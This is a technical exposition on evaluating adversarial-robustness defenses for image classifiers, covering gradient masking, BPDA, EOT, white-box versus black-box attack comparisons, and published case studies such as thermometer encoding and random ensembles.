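Let x_g be the image on which the gradient attack stopped, and x_b the adversarial image that the black-box attack found from the same original image. The evaluator computes the gradient attack's loss at both. If the loss is higher at x_b, the loss was a suitable objective, but the gradient attack failed to maximize it. If the loss is higher at x_g, which the model still classifies correctly, the attack was maximizing the wrong quantity.

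Cross-entropy can cause the second problem when there are many classes. Suppose that at x_g a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.30 and every other class about 0.08. The loss is 1.20 and the label is right. At x_b, the true class gets 0.45 and one wrong class gets 0.55, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select x_g over x_b. The margin doesn't have this problem, because it is negative exactly when the label is wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses and found that many evaluations had used a loss that even a perfect search could maximize without fooling the model.

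If the loss is higher at x_b, the evaluator runs PGD again from x_b. Only the starting point is unusual, and Pintor and colleagues note that gradient attacks can start from the original image, a perturbed copy or even an image of another class. If the loss climbs further, the gradients around x_b are usable and the obstacle is somewhere between x and x_b, so random starts may get past it. If the loss falls, the gradients are misleading there too. If the image doesn't move, the gradients are zero. These runs are only for diagnosis and don't count as successes for the gradient attack, because the black-box attack found the starting point.

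### Comparing the gradient with the loss

Every point on the straight line from x to x_b is within the budget, so the evaluator can measure the loss along that line and compare it with what the gradient predicts. With v = x_b − x, the predicted and measured rates of change are

$$\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\cdot v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L(\theta,x+tv,y)-L(\theta,x,y)}{t}$$

for values of t between about 0.001 and 1. In the one-pixel example, v is 0.10 and the slope is −20, so the gradient predicts −2. The measured rate is −2 at t = 0.005 but +2.25 at t = 0.2. The gradient is therefore correct, but only very close to the image. If the two rates disagree even at small t, the gradient itself is wrong, and if the measured rate changes from run to run, the model is random. (At very small t, 32-bit rounding can spoil the measurement, so it is worth repeating in 64-bit arithmetic.)

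Pintor and colleagues automate two similar checks and run them on ten images before the full attack. One flags a gradient that is zero or that the software can't compute. The other draws 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 from the image and measures how much the loss varies:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)$$

Here L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at a random point. A value of 10% or more suggests that the gradient is uninformative. They use the loss for a chosen wrong class, which is large on a clean image. With the true-class loss, L₀ may be almost zero, so the ratio could be large even for a smooth model.

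### Matching repairs to causes

| What the evaluator finds | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is right at small t and wrong at larger t | Sharp curvature | A random start, more steps, or gradients averaged over nearby points |
| The gradient is zero on confident images, but the logits still change | Saturated outputs | A loss on logit differences |
| The gradient is zero or missing on every image | A part with no useful derivative | BPDA |
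| The gradient changes each time the model runs | Randomness | EOT |
| The loss is higher at x_g than at x_b | An unsuitable loss | The margin, or each wrong class as a target in turn |
| The attack also fails on the undefended control, or discards an earlier success | A bug or bad settings | Corrected code or settings |

Pintor and colleagues first deal with missing and unstable gradients, because running a full attack is pointless until the gradients are usable. They then check for bugs and for attacks that stopped too early.

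Some of these repairs are simple. Adding a random first step made white-box attacks stronger than black-box attacks again on the ImageNet networks trained on one-step attacks, and a loss on logits broke the distilled networks. But a defense can need several repairs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined an ensemble whose designers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Its code computed the loss by taking the logarithm of each network's output, applying a softmax and then taking another logarithm, which is numerically very unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and using a loss on logit differences reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five random starts per class, and keeping any adversarial example found along the way reduced accuracy to below 5%.

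If a repair only partly improves the attack, this can show that the diagnosis is only partly right. Another of the thirteen defenses assigns an image to the class whose fixed point is closest to the image's features. The largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, much as in a distilled network, so the researchers tried dividing the logits by a constant. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and moved the features directly towards each wrong class's fixed point, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

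### BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a repair for defenses that contain a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defense runs a preprocessing step g and then an ordinary classifier f. The gradient of f(g(x)) is the gradient of f multiplied by the derivatives of g, and if those are zero, so is the product. BPDA runs the real g forwards, but uses the derivatives of a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. When g returns roughly the image it received, as JPEG compression does, the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

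$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker preprocesses the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to x̂. For a step inside the network, the attacker chooses a smooth function with similar outputs.

The real step has to stay in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. When they used the stand-in only in the backward pass, they reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, from the 46% its designers had reported. This is close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues measured with SPSA.

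Repairing the gradient attack can greatly lower the measured accuracy. Pintor and colleagues tested 100 images on a network with JPEG compression and an extra layer that distorts its outputs. Accuracy was 85% under the original direct attack and 51% under the best transfer attack from the undefended network. A PGD attack that used BPDA for both the compression and the extra layer, and maximized confidence in the wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 1%.

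Rounding inside a compressed network creates the same difficulty, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that the zero derivatives of rounding can make such a network look robust. Some evaluators also use BPDA to save computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the identity function as a stand-in for a diffusion model because the exact gradient takes too much time and memory. The exact gradient exists in that case and may guide the attack better, so a weak result with BPDA would be less convincing evidence of robustness.

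### EOT

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a repair for randomized defenses. If L_r(x) is the model's loss when its random choices are r, the attacker follows the average gradient over n draws:

$$\bar g(x) = \frac{\nabla_x L_{r_1}(x)+\nabla_x L_{r_2}(x)+\cdots+\nabla_x L_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

At every step, the attacker takes n fresh draws of the defense's random choices and averages the resulting gradients. This average approximates the gradient of the average loss over all the random choices. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and depends on how much the gradients vary, but not on how many random choices the defense could make.

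The designers of the defense that randomly resizes and pads images overlooked this. They thought an attack over many more random patterns would be computationally impossible, so they ran theirs over a small fixed set and measured 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns. They sampled patterns with EOT instead and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an image as adversarial only if the model misclassified it on all ten random draws.

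Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step to attack a defense that randomly switches off neurons. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. The defense's accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell to 0%.

EOT works only if each draw has a usable gradient, since the average of zero gradients is still zero. One defense rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, a process that is both random and non-differentiable. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA within each draw and then averaged the resulting gradients.

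Averaging can also help with a deterministic model if the attacker adds random noise to the image. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image change which outputs survive, so the loss jumps. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined this design with adversarial training. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, or about two million gradients per image. With 2,000 copies, Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network of this type from 67% to 9%, and their checks indicated that the attack could still improve.

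### Thermometer encoding in full

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With l levels, entry k is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 is above the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest, so its encoding is 1111110000. The slope of the loss with respect to that value is

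$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}\,\frac{d\tau_k}{dx}$$

A very small change to 0.66 leaves all ten entries unchanged, so every dτₖ/dx is zero. The sum is therefore also zero, however sensitive the network is to the entries.

Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in for the backward pass:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, the stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives the real encoding. (Their paper has a floor function here, which would round all ten entries down to zero.) The stand-in's derivative is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the last four. Suppose the network's sensitivities to the first six entries are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The true slope is zero, but BPDA adds these numbers and gets 1.5, so PGD makes the pixel lighter.

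This direction is only a guess. A value of 0.66 can't reach a threshold with a budget of 0.031, so changing it has no effect. A value of 0.69 has the same encoding, but raising it by 0.031 switches on the seventh entry. Whether the loss then rises depends on the network's sensitivity to that entry, which the stand-in leaves out. The guess should be right fairly often if neighboring entries have similar effects. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an exact gradient would, because each step is slightly wrong.

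Buckman and colleagues couldn't run ordinary PGD on their network, so they wrote a white-box attack that works on the discrete encodings. They also used seven steps of it for adversarial training. They reported that this raised the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. The table gives the rounded accuracies from Athalye and colleagues at ε = 0.031, in percent.

| Network | Designers' white-box attack | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | BPDA |
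|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50 | not reported | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 67 | 30 |

Ordinary adversarial training, without the encoding, gives about 50% at this budget. Under the designers' attack, the encoding therefore appeared to add 30 points. The transfer attack revealed the fault, but simply replacing 80% with 67% would still have left an apparent gain of 17 points. Under BPDA, the combined defense was about 20 points worse than adversarial training alone.

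Transfer results often understate the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

The weak attack also harmed training because, as Athalye and colleagues explain, the network learned to resist the designers' attack and couldn't adapt to the stronger one. The k-winners-take-all network also did far worse than adversarial training alone. Testing whether such a defense can add to adversarial training requires training it again with the repaired attack.

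### Networks trained with differential privacy

Masking can also appear in a network that nobody designed to resist attacks. Differentially private training limits how much a network reveals about any one training example. The standard algorithm clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise in proportion to C. Both steps act on gradients with respect to the weights, so they don't directly change the input gradients that an attacker uses.

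In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger trained small MNIST networks this way. On some of them, PGD's success rate stopped rising, even with more steps or a larger budget. An earlier study had taken similar results to mean that private training can improve robustness. The table compares one of these networks with an ordinary network of the same architecture.

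| Measurement | Ordinary network | Private network |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack success at Euclidean length 1 (%) | 19.1 | 95.3 |
| Boundary Attack success at Euclidean length 2 (%) | 83.2 | 99.7 |
| Perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed | 1.20 | 1.34 |

Boenisch and colleagues also treat the Boundary Attack doing at least as well as PGD as a sign of masking. That comparison isn't fair, because PGD had an ℓ∞ budget and the Boundary Attack a Euclidean one. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 can have a Euclidean length of 8.4 on MNIST, while a Euclidean budget of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel white. The last row of the table is better evidence, because perturbations are measured by Euclidean length for both attacks. The private network looks slightly more robust than the ordinary one under the gradient attack, but the Boundary Attack shows that it is much less robust.

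Boenisch and colleagues found that most of the gradients inside the private network were zero and the rest were extremely large. They did not repair the gradient attack. Saturated outputs can't be the whole explanation, because Carlini and Wagner's attack works on logits. A useful next step would be to start that attack from the Boundary Attack's images and see whether it can make the perturbations smaller. The architecture also matters, since a second one showed no plateau with the private training settings the team tried.

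### When to stop

The evaluator can stop repairing the gradient attack when it beats every black-box attack overall and few images remain on which only a black-box attack succeeds. The rate of two such images in 1,000 on the PGD-trained network is a reasonable guide. Doubling the number of steps should no longer improve the attack, and it should still work on the undefended control. It is best to run these checks on new images, because the evaluator has fitted the repairs to the old ones.

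The black-box attacks must also run again and test the part that needed repair. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses BPDA for a step inside a detector of adversarial images and then runs a query attack to check for masking. But the query attack uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can't show whether BPDA gave useful gradients for the detector.

Sometimes the gradient attack remains weaker than the black-box attack even after repairs. A gap of a fraction of a percentage point may not matter, as with Square Attack's narrow lead on the provably robust MNIST network. If the gap is larger, the evaluator should combine the attacks' results image by image, report the resulting accuracy as an upper bound on robust accuracy, and list each repair with its effect. The evaluator should also state that the gradient attack is still unreliable on this model, so its failures on the remaining images are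 weak evidence of robustness.

Athalye and colleagues did something similar for Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST image with one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial images among the generative model's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real defense searches imperfectly for its replacements, so it altered these images and spoiled the attack. BPDA succeeded against the real defense on only 45% of images. In their summary, they list the defense's accuracy as 55% and note that its underlying principle gives 0%, with the imperfect search accounting for the difference.

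## Masked gradients that the comparison misses

A gradient attack can beat every black-box attack an evaluator tries and still miss most of a model's adversarial examples. The comparison exposes a fault only when the gradient attack g leaves higher accuracy than the black-box attack b. Otherwise,

$$A^* \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}(g) \;\le\; \mathrm{acc}(b)$$

and the accuracy under the gradient attack can be too high by anything from zero to acc(b) − A*. The accuracy under the black-box attack is therefore a detection limit. Suppose a model has no true robustness and the black-box attack leaves it with 75% accuracy. A gradient attack could leave 74% and nobody would see a reversal.

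A weak black-box attack raises this limit and lets a defense's designers report higher accuracy against black-box attackers. Both effects benefit the designers, but they may choose a weak attack without being dishonest. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have put great effort into a defense easily assume that it works, especially once the standard attacks have failed. They urge designers to then try as hard as possible to break it.

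The designers of k-winners-take-all networks tested them with what they called the strongest black-box attack, images crafted on an independently trained copy. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues disagree that it is the strongest, because networks that start from different random weights can end up with very different internal representations. Their biggest concern is that the evaluation included no query attacks. Croce and Hein later ran Square Attack on a network of this type in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. The attack left 20.44% accuracy, compared with the 52.4% that the designers had reported.

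### Perturbations that don't transfer

The guided denoiser is a network that cleans up an image before an ordinary ImageNet classifier classifies it. Its designers trained it on adversarial images so that the classifier's logits for the cleaned image would match those for the original. It won a 2017 competition in which other teams submitted black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that, on easy images chosen by the organizers, it averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks but only 11.8% against some of them. An evaluator who used a typical submitted attack as the black-box attack would have had a detection limit of around 95%.

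The designers also reported a white-box result, but Uesato and colleagues found that the attack used only the undefended classifier's gradients, which makes it a transfer attack. In their own tests, accuracy was 75% under this attack and 0% under PGD on the complete model.

The denoiser's own gradients were usable, so the comparison missed no masking here. But another defense could resist transferred images just as well and also mask its gradients. PGD might leave that defense with 60% accuracy, and the comparison would still look normal.

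Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an attack would find a model's adversarial examples if any existed. A transfer attack might not, even with unlimited computing time, because it finds the worst image for the surrogate, and that image may not fool the defended model. They cite an earlier MNIST experiment in which cleaning up images protected a classifier from attackers who ignored the cleaning step but made the combined model more vulnerable to attackers who included it.

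### Training on transferred perturbations

A defense can also include training on the kind of attack the comparison uses. Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training to avoid the degenerate minimum of one-step training. It replaces half the images in each training batch with Step-LL images, which are computed with gradients from either the network in training or a fixed network. The network in training can't weaken perturbations from a fixed network, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed images correctly.

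The table shows ImageNet error rates in percent. The transferred images came from three networks that were not used in training and from an ensemble of those three.

| Network and training | No attack | Direct Step-LL | Strongest of 20 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, Step-LL | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
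| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

With three fixed networks, the reversal disappears, and the direct attack beats the strongest transfer attack by almost ten points. But Tramèr and colleagues report that stronger white-box attacks did about as well after ensemble training as before it. On the Inception v3 trained only with Step-LL, a two-step gradient attack gave an error rate of 58.3% and the random-step attack 64.8%. The 43.3% from the direct Step-LL attack therefore probably understates the white-box error rate by 15 points or more.

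The reversal disappeared because the transfer attacks' error rate fell by 7 points and the direct attack's rose by 17. One reason for the rise is that only a quarter of the adversarial training images now came from the network's own gradients. Another is that those gradients had become more useful. Step-LL reached 18% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 7% after ordinary Step-LL training and 19% on an undefended network. The normal order therefore partly reflects a real decrease in masking, but it still doesn't support the 43.3% figure.

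Tramèr and colleagues wanted protection from transfer attacks, and they acknowledge that their networks are not robust to white-box ones. They didn't test query attacks, but they note that an attacker who can see the model's scores could take a random step, estimate the gradient there, and then take a gradient step. If the estimate were accurate, this attack should do about as well as its white-box version, and a black-box attack would again beat a weaker white-box one.

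### Random ensembles

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They trained only this front end, on adversarial images, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end is fully differentiable and barely changes the image, yet it makes the combined model's gradients almost useless. They also built ensembles of three models, with one chosen at random to answer each query.

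The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column is for PGD with BPDA, which uses the classifier's gradients but not the front end's.

| Defense | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 0 | 1 | not run |
| Front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 92 | 2 | 76 | not run |
| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

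Of the two attacks, the front end stops only PGD and the random choice stops only Square Attack. For a single classifier with a front end, the comparison works very well and shows a reversal of 87 points. Adding the random choice shrinks the reversal to 15 points. An evaluator who noticed this smaller reversal and reported 74% would still overstate the model's robustness by at least 71 points.

The reversal almost vanished for the random ensemble when Boytsov and colleagues used classifiers that had already had adversarial training, at 2/255. AutoAttack's gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy for both the ensemble and a single classifier with a front end. Adding Square Attack reduced the single classifier's accuracy to 41.0%, but the ensemble's only to 90.8%. The ensemble's drop is 8 images out of 500, and lucky draws may account for some of them. An attack designed for the ensemble reduced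 its accuracy to 18.2%.

The designed attack crafted images on the classifiers without their front ends and then submitted them to the full ensemble. It is a transfer attack whose surrogate is the defended network without its defense, the first surrogate in the minimum set. The comparison would have shown a reversal of 74 points with that surrogate, but it did not reveal the masking because the black-box attack it used was a query attack.

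Random outputs hurt Square Attack because it keeps or discards each change by comparing two measurements, which may come from different models. Suppose the three models have margins of 2, 5 and 8 on an image, and the attack tries a square that would lower all three by 0.5. If the attack's best recorded margin is 2, from the first model, it keeps the square only if the new measurement also comes from the first model, so it discards a useful change two times out of three. If the recorded margin is 5, the attack has a one-in-three chance of keeping a square that raises every margin by 0.5, because the first model would return 2.5.

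Gradient attacks work better than query attacks against randomness because one backward pass gives a slope for every pixel value, while a query gives only the scores for one image. Models with the same architecture also share many adversarial examples, so PGD defeated the three plain classifiers without averaging. Boytsov and colleagues then tested a random ensemble of three different architectures, without front ends. PGD reduced the models' accuracy to 30% on average when it attacked them individually, but only to 64% when it attacked the ensemble. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over several draws, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

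Averaging helps query attacks too, but it multiplies the number of queries. When Croce and Hein averaged 20 runs for each square, they limited the attack to 1,000 squares because of the extra time. That limit may be one reason the attack left the randomized CIFAR-10 defense mentioned earlier with 78.61% accuracy, while a gradient attack left it with 48.81%. So a random model can show the normal order, with the gradient attack stronger, only because its randomness has weakened the query attack.

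### Two defenses that passed the check

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep each class's features close together and far from those of other classes. They gave three reasons to think their method doesn't obfuscate gradients: multi-step attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, their best network kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD and 88.8% on adversarial images crafted on VGG-19.

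The transfer attack was too weak against the defended network to be a useful check. The network had 91.89% accuracy with no attack, so PGD would have failed the check only if it had lowered accuracy by about 3 points or less. The transferred images did reduce an undefended network with the same architecture to 29.1%. Mustafa and colleagues also tried two adversarially trained surrogates, which lowered the defended network's accuracy to about 72%. That was a better test, but PGD would have failed it only by leaving accuracy above about 72%, and the actual PGD result was far lower.

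Croce and Hein later tested a network from the same work. They list its reported robust accuracy as 32.32% at 8/255, and the table gives its accuracy under their attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 33.91 |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 8.16 |
| All four attacks in AutoAttack | 0.28 |

Even Square Attack would not have beaten the reported white-box figure. But APGD-CE removed three quarters of the apparent robustness, so the network's gradients were mostly usable. Mustafa and colleagues' PGD attack was probably too weak, with only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The network was not robust, though they may well have been right that it doesn't obfuscate its gradients.

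Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers that estimate how probable an image is under each class and choose the class that fits best. They used black-box attacks to check for gradient masking. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, one of their classifiers kept 29.7% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, and 79.0% under SPSA, a black-box attack. Transfer attacks from surrogates trained on the classifier's outputs also did worse than PGD. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the improved robustness.

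These classifiers draw new samples of hidden variables on every run, so their outputs are random. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same unperturbed image gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. SPSA estimates gradients from small differences between scores, so this noise may explain much of its poor result.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then found that only one of the four terms that make up each class's score varied much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, with 100 random samples per class instead of ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues had run their masking checks on MNIST and on a two-class set of airplanes and frogs, but not on the ten-class CIFAR-10 model.

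Their own results contained a warning. On MNIST, a version of PGD with momentum left the same classifier with 4.97% accuracy, while ordinary PGD left about 30%. Ordinary PGD was therefore missing many adversarial examples, even though it beat every black-box attack in the comparison. (Li and colleagues did say that they weren't claiming robustness to all possible attacks.)

Results at very large budgets can also reveal masking. Li and colleagues' attacks failed to reduce accuracy to zero on MNIST even at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can get more than about 10% of identical images right when they come from ten equally common classes. Accuracy above that level proves, without a second attack, that the attack is missing adversarial examples. The ensemble with the unstable logarithms kept nearly 40% accuracy at this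 budget. Its designers took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against masking, while Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call the 40% a telltale sign of it.

### What a clean comparison supports

The comparison is still worth running. A transfer attack takes little effort, since an evaluator can craft the images once and reuse them on many defenses. This comparison exposed masked gradients in thermometer encoding, distilled networks and networks trained on one-step attacks. After their ImageNet results, Tramèr and colleagues advised researchers to always consider both white-box and black-box attackers.

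Croce and Hein's results give a rough idea of how often a query attack would have helped. In their main results, 11 networks had accuracy under AutoAttack more than 10 points below the reported figure. Square Attack alone, with 5,000 queries per image, brought accuracy below the reported figure on six of the 11. On three of those six, the gap was smaller than two points, so an evaluator might have ignored it.

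Let p be the evaluator's initial estimate of the chance that a white-box result is badly inflated, and s the share of inflated results that the comparison catches. If the comparison never flags a sound result, the chance after a clean comparison is

$$P(\text{inflated} \mid \text{no reversal}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

With p = 0.5 and s = 6/11, a clean comparison lowers the chance that the result is inflated from 50% to 31%. If the black-box attack catches only one inflated result in ten, a clean comparison lowers that chance only to 47%, a drop hardly worth reporting. The evaluator can't know s exactly, but if the attack fails to expose a deliberately masked control model, its s is probably low.

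Carlini and colleagues include this comparison in a checklist of common evaluation mistakes, but warn that the checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient", so a defense could satisfy every item and still be ineffective. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines could have poor evaluations. Carlini and colleagues put more weight on adaptive attacks, in which the evaluator asks what could defeat the particular defense and then tries it.

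An author who finds no reversal can claim that specific black-box attacks, with stated surrogates and query budgets, did not beat the gradient attack on the test images. If those attacks also revealed masking in a control model known to have it, and clearly lowered the defended model's accuracy, the author can add that severe masking of the same kind is unlikely. Mustafa and colleagues could have said that ten-step PGD beat their transfer attacks and that robust accuracy was at most 46.7%, but their comparison couldn't show that it was close to that figure.
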